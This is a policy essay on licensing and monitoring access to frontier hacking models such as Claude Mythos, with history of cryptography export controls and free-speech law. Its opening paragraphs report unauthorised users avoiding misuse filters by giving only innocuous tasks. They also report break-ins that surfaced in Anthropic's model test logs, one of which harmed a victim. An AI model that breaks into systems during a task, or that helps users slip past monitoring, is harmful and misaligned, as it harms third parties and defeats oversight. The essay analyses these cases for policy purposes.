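A company has to notice misuse before it can cut off the user responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the forum group gave Mythos Preview only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. A filter for harmful requests would have found none. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after it got in. Checking which person and device sent each request would have been more useful in this case than checking its content.

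Searching old logs can reveal what live monitoring missed, although it may take months. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of its models' tests. That search missed a set of tests in which the models had internet access, and the company didn't find a fourth break-in, from January, until August. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Suspending an account in August would not have prevented the harm in January, but the logs allowed Anthropic to tell the victim.

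Keeping logs reduces users' privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring every request intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs does. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that scans for misuse automatically without retaining customers' data. This suits a bank or a law firm, but may again leave investigators with no conversations to review. For the most dangerous tier, it would be safer to keep encrypted logs for a year or so and require an independent person's approval to open them.

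### Who goes without

Every restriction on attackers also keeps out some defenders. Anthropic gave Apple and JPMorganChase access in April 2026, while a typical regional hospital could not apply until October. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, because they may be unable to keep up. These companies are also the least likely to have a certificate or a dedicated testing team to show a licensing body.

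Independent researchers without access to a model cannot check what the company claims about it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. He probably goes too far on the first point, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. But AISI had special access, and a university researcher without that access could not repeat the test.

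Foreign users are in the weakest position, because a government abroad can withdraw their access. The June suspension also shut out Americans, but only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A permanent licensing scheme would record every user's nationality, making a ban on foreigners much easier to enforce.

The companies that choose who gets access also gain power over competition. Glasswing's early partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026), Palo Alto soon released an update with five times its usual number of fixes. This helped its customers, but a competitor without the model had to search for flaws in its own products more slowly.

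A public agency could make fairer decisions, but it would probably ask existing licence holders to help write the criteria, and they would have an incentive to recommend the certificates they already hold. The agency could limit this bias by publishing how often it refuses small applicants and by accepting evidence that costs nothing, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws.

### The Open-Weight Paradox

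In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes objects more broadly that restricting access may move a risk somewhere less visible without reducing it. He starts from the shortage of computing power. Public cloud companies have data centres in only 39 countries, and they offer GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, in only 30 of those. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large GPU clusters. Most countries therefore cannot train a frontier model and have to rent one from abroad or adapt one whose weights are free to download.

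Gomes expects that if the rented models become hard to get, staff will use unapproved tools, countries will depend even more on a few foreign cloud companies, and some customers will move to providers outside Western regulation. Activity that a company could have monitored would then take place where nobody can see it.

He supports this with evidence from other restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The research company Gartner surveyed 302 heads of cybersecurity, and 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found are another example.

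None of this shows what happens when a company refuses someone a particular hacking model. An employee who ignores a workplace ban can usually use the same chatbot at home, but someone who can't get Mythos has to use a weaker model, because open-weight models are about half a year behind at hacking. Restricting access does push people to other models, but for a while those models are less dangerous.

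Gomes also accepts that subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more users under supervision. That resembles a certified-user programme with lower prices and more foreign members, so he mainly objects to narrow programmes. He suggests that bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, could check compliance in their own regions. A similar body could certify a Brazilian hospital without leaving the decision to Anthropic or the US government.

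Gomes would prefer to publish weights but build controls into the chips that run them. A tamper-proof module on each chip would record large training runs, tie every copy of the most capable models to a registered machine, and report periodically to an oversight body. This could eventually make open models easier to trace. But Gomes says that his first set of rules would not restrict how people use a model, so they would not stop a registered user from using one to attack a hospital. Chips without the modules would also stay in use for years.

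### Whether defenders used their head start

Supporters of limited access usually argue that even a few months help if defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Project Glasswing is the best available test of this argument. In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the hard part was now verifying and repairing them.

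Some large organisations did fix many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It is less clear how many of these Cloudflare had fixed by then.

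Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public figures. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes, or about 0.6%. That percentage makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a breakdown of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register:

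| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 flaws they knew about, or 4.3%, down from 6.1% in May. The register recorded 15 new fixes after early September. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,866 would take more than 50 years.

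The register may be out of date, however. Garrity (2026), VulnCheck's researcher, found that Anthropic had not updated it between May and early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the register covers only open-source projects, so it omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. A fair estimate of the programme's benefit would need to count those flaws too, but most partners have not published the numbers.

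The quality of the reports also varies. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its assessed findings are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports he received, concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. These results may not contradict Anthropic's figure, because the company has begun sending some maintainers reports that its staff have not checked, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to volunteers.

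The head start therefore seems to have been valuable where the organisation that found a flaw could also repair it, as Mozilla could. Elsewhere it produced a long list of known weaknesses that would be dangerous if it leaked. Giving the model to more people would not have solved this, since maintainers were already short of time. Paying maintainers to write and test repairs would help more. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs to users. The last step is essential because a repair protects only the people who install it.

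### Regulating uses instead of models

The main alternative is to leave models unregulated and punish people who use them harmfully. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues for this approach. The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar case, noting that the law punishes attacking someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. a16z invests in AI companies that would have to obey rules on models, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

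Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, makes the argument with more attention to public safety. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he says that a model's creator, like a web browser's developer, cannot guarantee that people will use the product harmlessly. He says that if the law holds creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build models. Howard would instead regulate how people use AI in risky fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

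This approach has advantages. A security researcher would not need permission to use a model, and no company would decide which defenders got the best tools. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, a country can also govern how people use AI within its borders, but it can't control frontier development worldwide on its own.

Regulating how AI is used works best when the user is an identifiable organisation that can change its behaviour. A hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic system has an address, a regulator and money to pay damages. Such regulation works badly against a criminal gang abroad. Hacking a hospital is already a crime, and a new law against doing it with AI would add little if the police can't find or arrest the hackers. Checking users before giving them access can stop some of them. It also gives investigators a name if a certified user commits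 the crime, which makes laws on use easier to enforce.

The uses of a general-purpose model are also too varied to list. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, compared trying to list them to a losing game of whac-a-mole and argued that some extreme risks come from the model itself. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* argues that regulating by use often covers far more activity than a rule on a few models would. For example, a rule on AI in healthcare could apply to a clinic that uses a chatbot to schedule appointments, while a licence for the models best at hacking would not.

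A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can anticipate every tool and setting a system will encounter, and that governments should regulate AI as they regulate driving or medicine. Drivers and doctors need licences, so governments can regulate how AI is used and also license its users. A sensible law could leave ordinary models unrestricted and punish their harmful use, while requiring users to be certified for the few models whose misuse could do damage that punishment would not repair.

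The Carnegie Endowment proposes a third approach, regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. It thinks rules tied to particular models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Under such a law, an agency could inspect how Anthropic and OpenAI choose users, supervise contractors and respond to misuse, without vetting every user itself. The law would need a separate rule for smaller developers, since a company too small to be inspected could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

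## Controls on software: cryptography, intrusion tools and free speech

The licensing schemes for pesticides, pathogens and medicines control physical goods, but governments have also tried to control dangerous software, which people can copy as easily as a model's weights. The United States limited exports of strong cryptography until 2000, and in 2013 a group of countries agreed to control the trade in hacking tools. In both cases, honest users needed to exchange the software, or knowledge about it, with people abroad. The cryptography rules also led to lawsuits over whether publishing code is free speech.

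### Cryptography as a munition

Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages, and the government feared that good encryption software would make those messages unreadable. Until late 1996 it classed such software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Under the rules that followed, "export" included posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

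From 1992 officials readily approved some products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by trying keys on idle computers for eight days. American companies that wanted to sell abroad had to weaken their products or make two versions. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere.

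In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). It was soon on the internet and in use abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies people already had.

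The rules also required a licence to export source code, the version of a program that people write and read, on a floppy disk, but not to export the same text in a book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Printing and scanning would be impractical for a frontier model, because a trillion weights would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 numbers a page.

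### Why the controls gave way

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed how little protection 56 bits gave. For less than $250,000 it built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every possible key would take:

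| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

In January 2000 the US Commerce Department dropped most of the controls. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was.

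The government retreated mainly because the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The mathematics was published, and a competent programmer could turn it into software without a large budget. American companies were losing sales, and the controls were helping the intelligence agencies less and less. Online shopping had also given millions of people a reason to want strong encryption. The lawsuits added pressure, but no final ruling forced the change.

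Frontier models are much harder to make than encryption software, so an export control can work for the roughly six months that open-weight models take to catch up. The history of cryptography is therefore a better argument for temporary controls on the newest models than for permanent ones.

The weak export versions also caused trouble long after the rules had changed, because many web servers still accepted export-grade encryption that nobody had switched off. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone positioned between a browser and a server could trick them into using a 512-bit RSA key. RSA is a type of encryption that needs much longer keys than the ones in the table, and a 512-bit key could be broken in about seven hours with $100 of rented computing. Two months later, another team published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers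 use to agree on a key. After a week of preparatory calculation, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

The rules were meant to weaken encryption only abroad, but they also put Americans using American websites at risk. A public model with limited hacking abilities doesn't create this danger, since nobody's security depends on the model being strong. The shutdown mechanism that the AI Kill Switch Act would require is a closer parallel, because an attacker who took control of it could switch off a service that hospitals rely on.

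### Intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and each member writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", partly because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covers software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that takes data or makes a program follow someone else's instructions.

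The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it. They did not apply to intrusion software itself, so travelling with a virus on a laptop did not require an export licence.

Security researchers objected that "technology" covered much of their defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a detailed explanation of how an attacker could exploit it and sends it to the software's maker, who may be abroad. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. An American company might also need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign staff. When Commerce proposed US rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and it never adopted that version. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because the controls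 were difficult to comply with.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to a cyberattack. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Fable jailbreak, helped negotiate the change. The United States adopted its own version of the controls in 2021, with a general permission for many exports.

The 2017 exemptions depend on why people exchange information, because a report to a software maker and a report to a criminal may contain the same text. Purpose is harder to check than key length, but it distinguishes defenders from attackers much better. A law on restricted AI models would need a similar exemption, so that a hospital under attack could send a model's findings to a foreign software company without waiting for a permit.

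### The 2025 rule on model weights

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It dealt mainly with advanced chips but also contained what the law firm Steptoe calls the first export controls on AI model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries.

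The rule also covered cloud computing, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent American chips, train a powerful model on them and transfer the weights to China. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which in effect restricted what providers could sell to Chinese customers.

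Published weights were exempt, so a developer might have needed a licence to send a model to one company in Brazil but not to publish it for everyone, including the Chinese military. The exemption makes little sense as a way to control dangerous models, because publication is the one form of export that nobody can reverse. It is easier to justify legally, since export law generally does not cover published information and a ban on publishing would have risked a free-speech lawsuit.

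The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This sensibly avoided the main mistake of the cryptography controls, which restricted American products even when foreigners could get equally good ones elsewhere.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claims that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the suspension of Anthropic's models a year later, told officials not to enforce the rule.

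The press release did not repeal the diffusion rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, reports that the bureau planned a formal repeal by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Despite its faults, the diffusion rule had a published threshold and gave companies four months to prepare, whereas the letter that suspended Fable and Mythos took effect immediately.

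### What the courts decided about source code

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish an academic paper on it, its source code, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued. In May 1999, an appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

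The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that an expressive work does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who seek encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code.

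The Ninth Circuit's holding was much narrower than "code is speech", which is how people often sum up the case. The court said that much software is surely not expressive, and it expressed no opinion about object code, the form that a computer executes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) overstates the decision by saying that the court declined to protect object code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could decide. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, although other courts have cited it.

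Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the restricted code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, and that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but did not decide whether it did in this case. They sent the case back to the lower court because the department had just changed its rules.

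### Whether the reasoning covers weights

Courts gave source code First Amendment protection because programmers read it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't cover weights, because even a skilled engineer can't tell what they mean by looking at them and their main purpose is to make a computer do something.

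A defender of open models could reply that weights are the most precise way to explain how a model works, but Rozenshtein argues that this would not make them speech. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, almost any object or action would be speech about itself.

Another possible reply is that weights are a kind of scientific data, which may have some protection even though people can't read it unaided. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but thinks their main use as instructions to a machine matters more. Rozenshtein's view is probably right for a frontier model, but it is less convincing for a small model that a researcher publishes so that colleagues can study how its weights produce a particular behaviour,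 because Bernstein did something similar with Snuffle. A law could avoid the problem by covering only models with specified dangerous abilities.

Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, also expect courts to find that the First Amendment does not protect model weights. But they think it probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. A government could therefore find it easier to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model than from publishing the method for making one.

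### Hosted models and their users

A user licence for a hosted model stops unlicensed people from getting the model's answers, but it does not stop anyone from publishing weights. Unlicensed people's best free-speech argument is therefore about what they want to say with the model or learn from it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a language model as their own speech, amplified by a tool. They add that the Supreme Court has protected listeners as well as speakers. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have such rights. He notes that the government could not ban a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected.

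Courts have not resolved whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to decide that they were. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled. He thinks many chatbot answers are protected speech.

TechFreedom, a think tank, argues that most current proposals for regulating AI answers, such as bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI, would fail strict scrutiny, the test for rules that single out speech because of its content. Such a rule must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. The government would have a much stronger case for restricting help with biological weapons. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme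 Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Much of what a hacking model does is conduct rather than speech. A model that explains a software flaw resembles a textbook, but nobody has a free-speech right to break into a network with an AI agent. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the code as partly speech but allowed the restriction because of what the program did. A licence that covered only a model's ability to carry out attacks would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered the whole model, which people also use to write essays and political speeches.

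A licensing law could also be challenged for the statements it requires companies to make. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator would probably raise fewer difficulties than requiring public statements.

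### Why a prior licence is harder to defend than later punishment

If a law punishes harmful publication, people can publish first, and the government must then prove in court that they broke the law. Under a licensing law, an official can prevent publication by refusing permission or not replying. American courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that applicants may censor themselves to please the official and that the official can hide an abuse of power. It cited software vendors who kept quiet about their dissatisfaction with the encryption rules because they depended on the regulators. AI companies that need the Commerce Department's goodwill have a similar incentive to keep quiet. The Cato Institute also fears that officials could use their power over models to punish protected expression.

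A licensing scheme for speech may survive if it has the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The restraint must be brief, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the government must bear the burden of proof. The encryption rules did badly on these points, and newer proposals would do better:

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 | FRONTIER Act | Public user licence outlined earlier |
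|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 days, but none after referral to the President | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | 20 working days for a decision |
| Independent review | None | Usually only after a final order | Appeal to a tribunal |
| Burden of proof | Applicant had to obtain approval | Secretary must show adequate evidence | Applicant must show identity and competence |

If courts treated the release of a model as speech, the first 45 days under the FRONTIER Act would be the part of the Act most open to legal challenge. Anthropic's draft would be less open to challenge because a judge would have to approve any suspension. The user licence would need a right of appeal from the tribunal to a court, and perhaps a rule that the agency must justify each refusal. Judges have disagreed about whether every licensing scheme needs all of the *Freedman* safeguards.

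In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permit systems that apply regardless of what people say do not need the procedural safeguards required of censorship schemes, provided that officials follow clear standards. Mark and Scher think that a licence based on safety tests might qualify for this exemption. But they concede that a test for bioweapon instructions has to examine the content of a model's answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny instead.

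The government can also restrain a publication that would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. It failed to prove such damage in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published much of the same information.

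Punishing someone for publishing a model's weights can't undo the release. This is a good reason to require a check before publication, although the government would still need evidence about the particular model. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it. Requiring users to get a licence first is therefore easiest to defend when the model could help them do serious damage before anyone could react.
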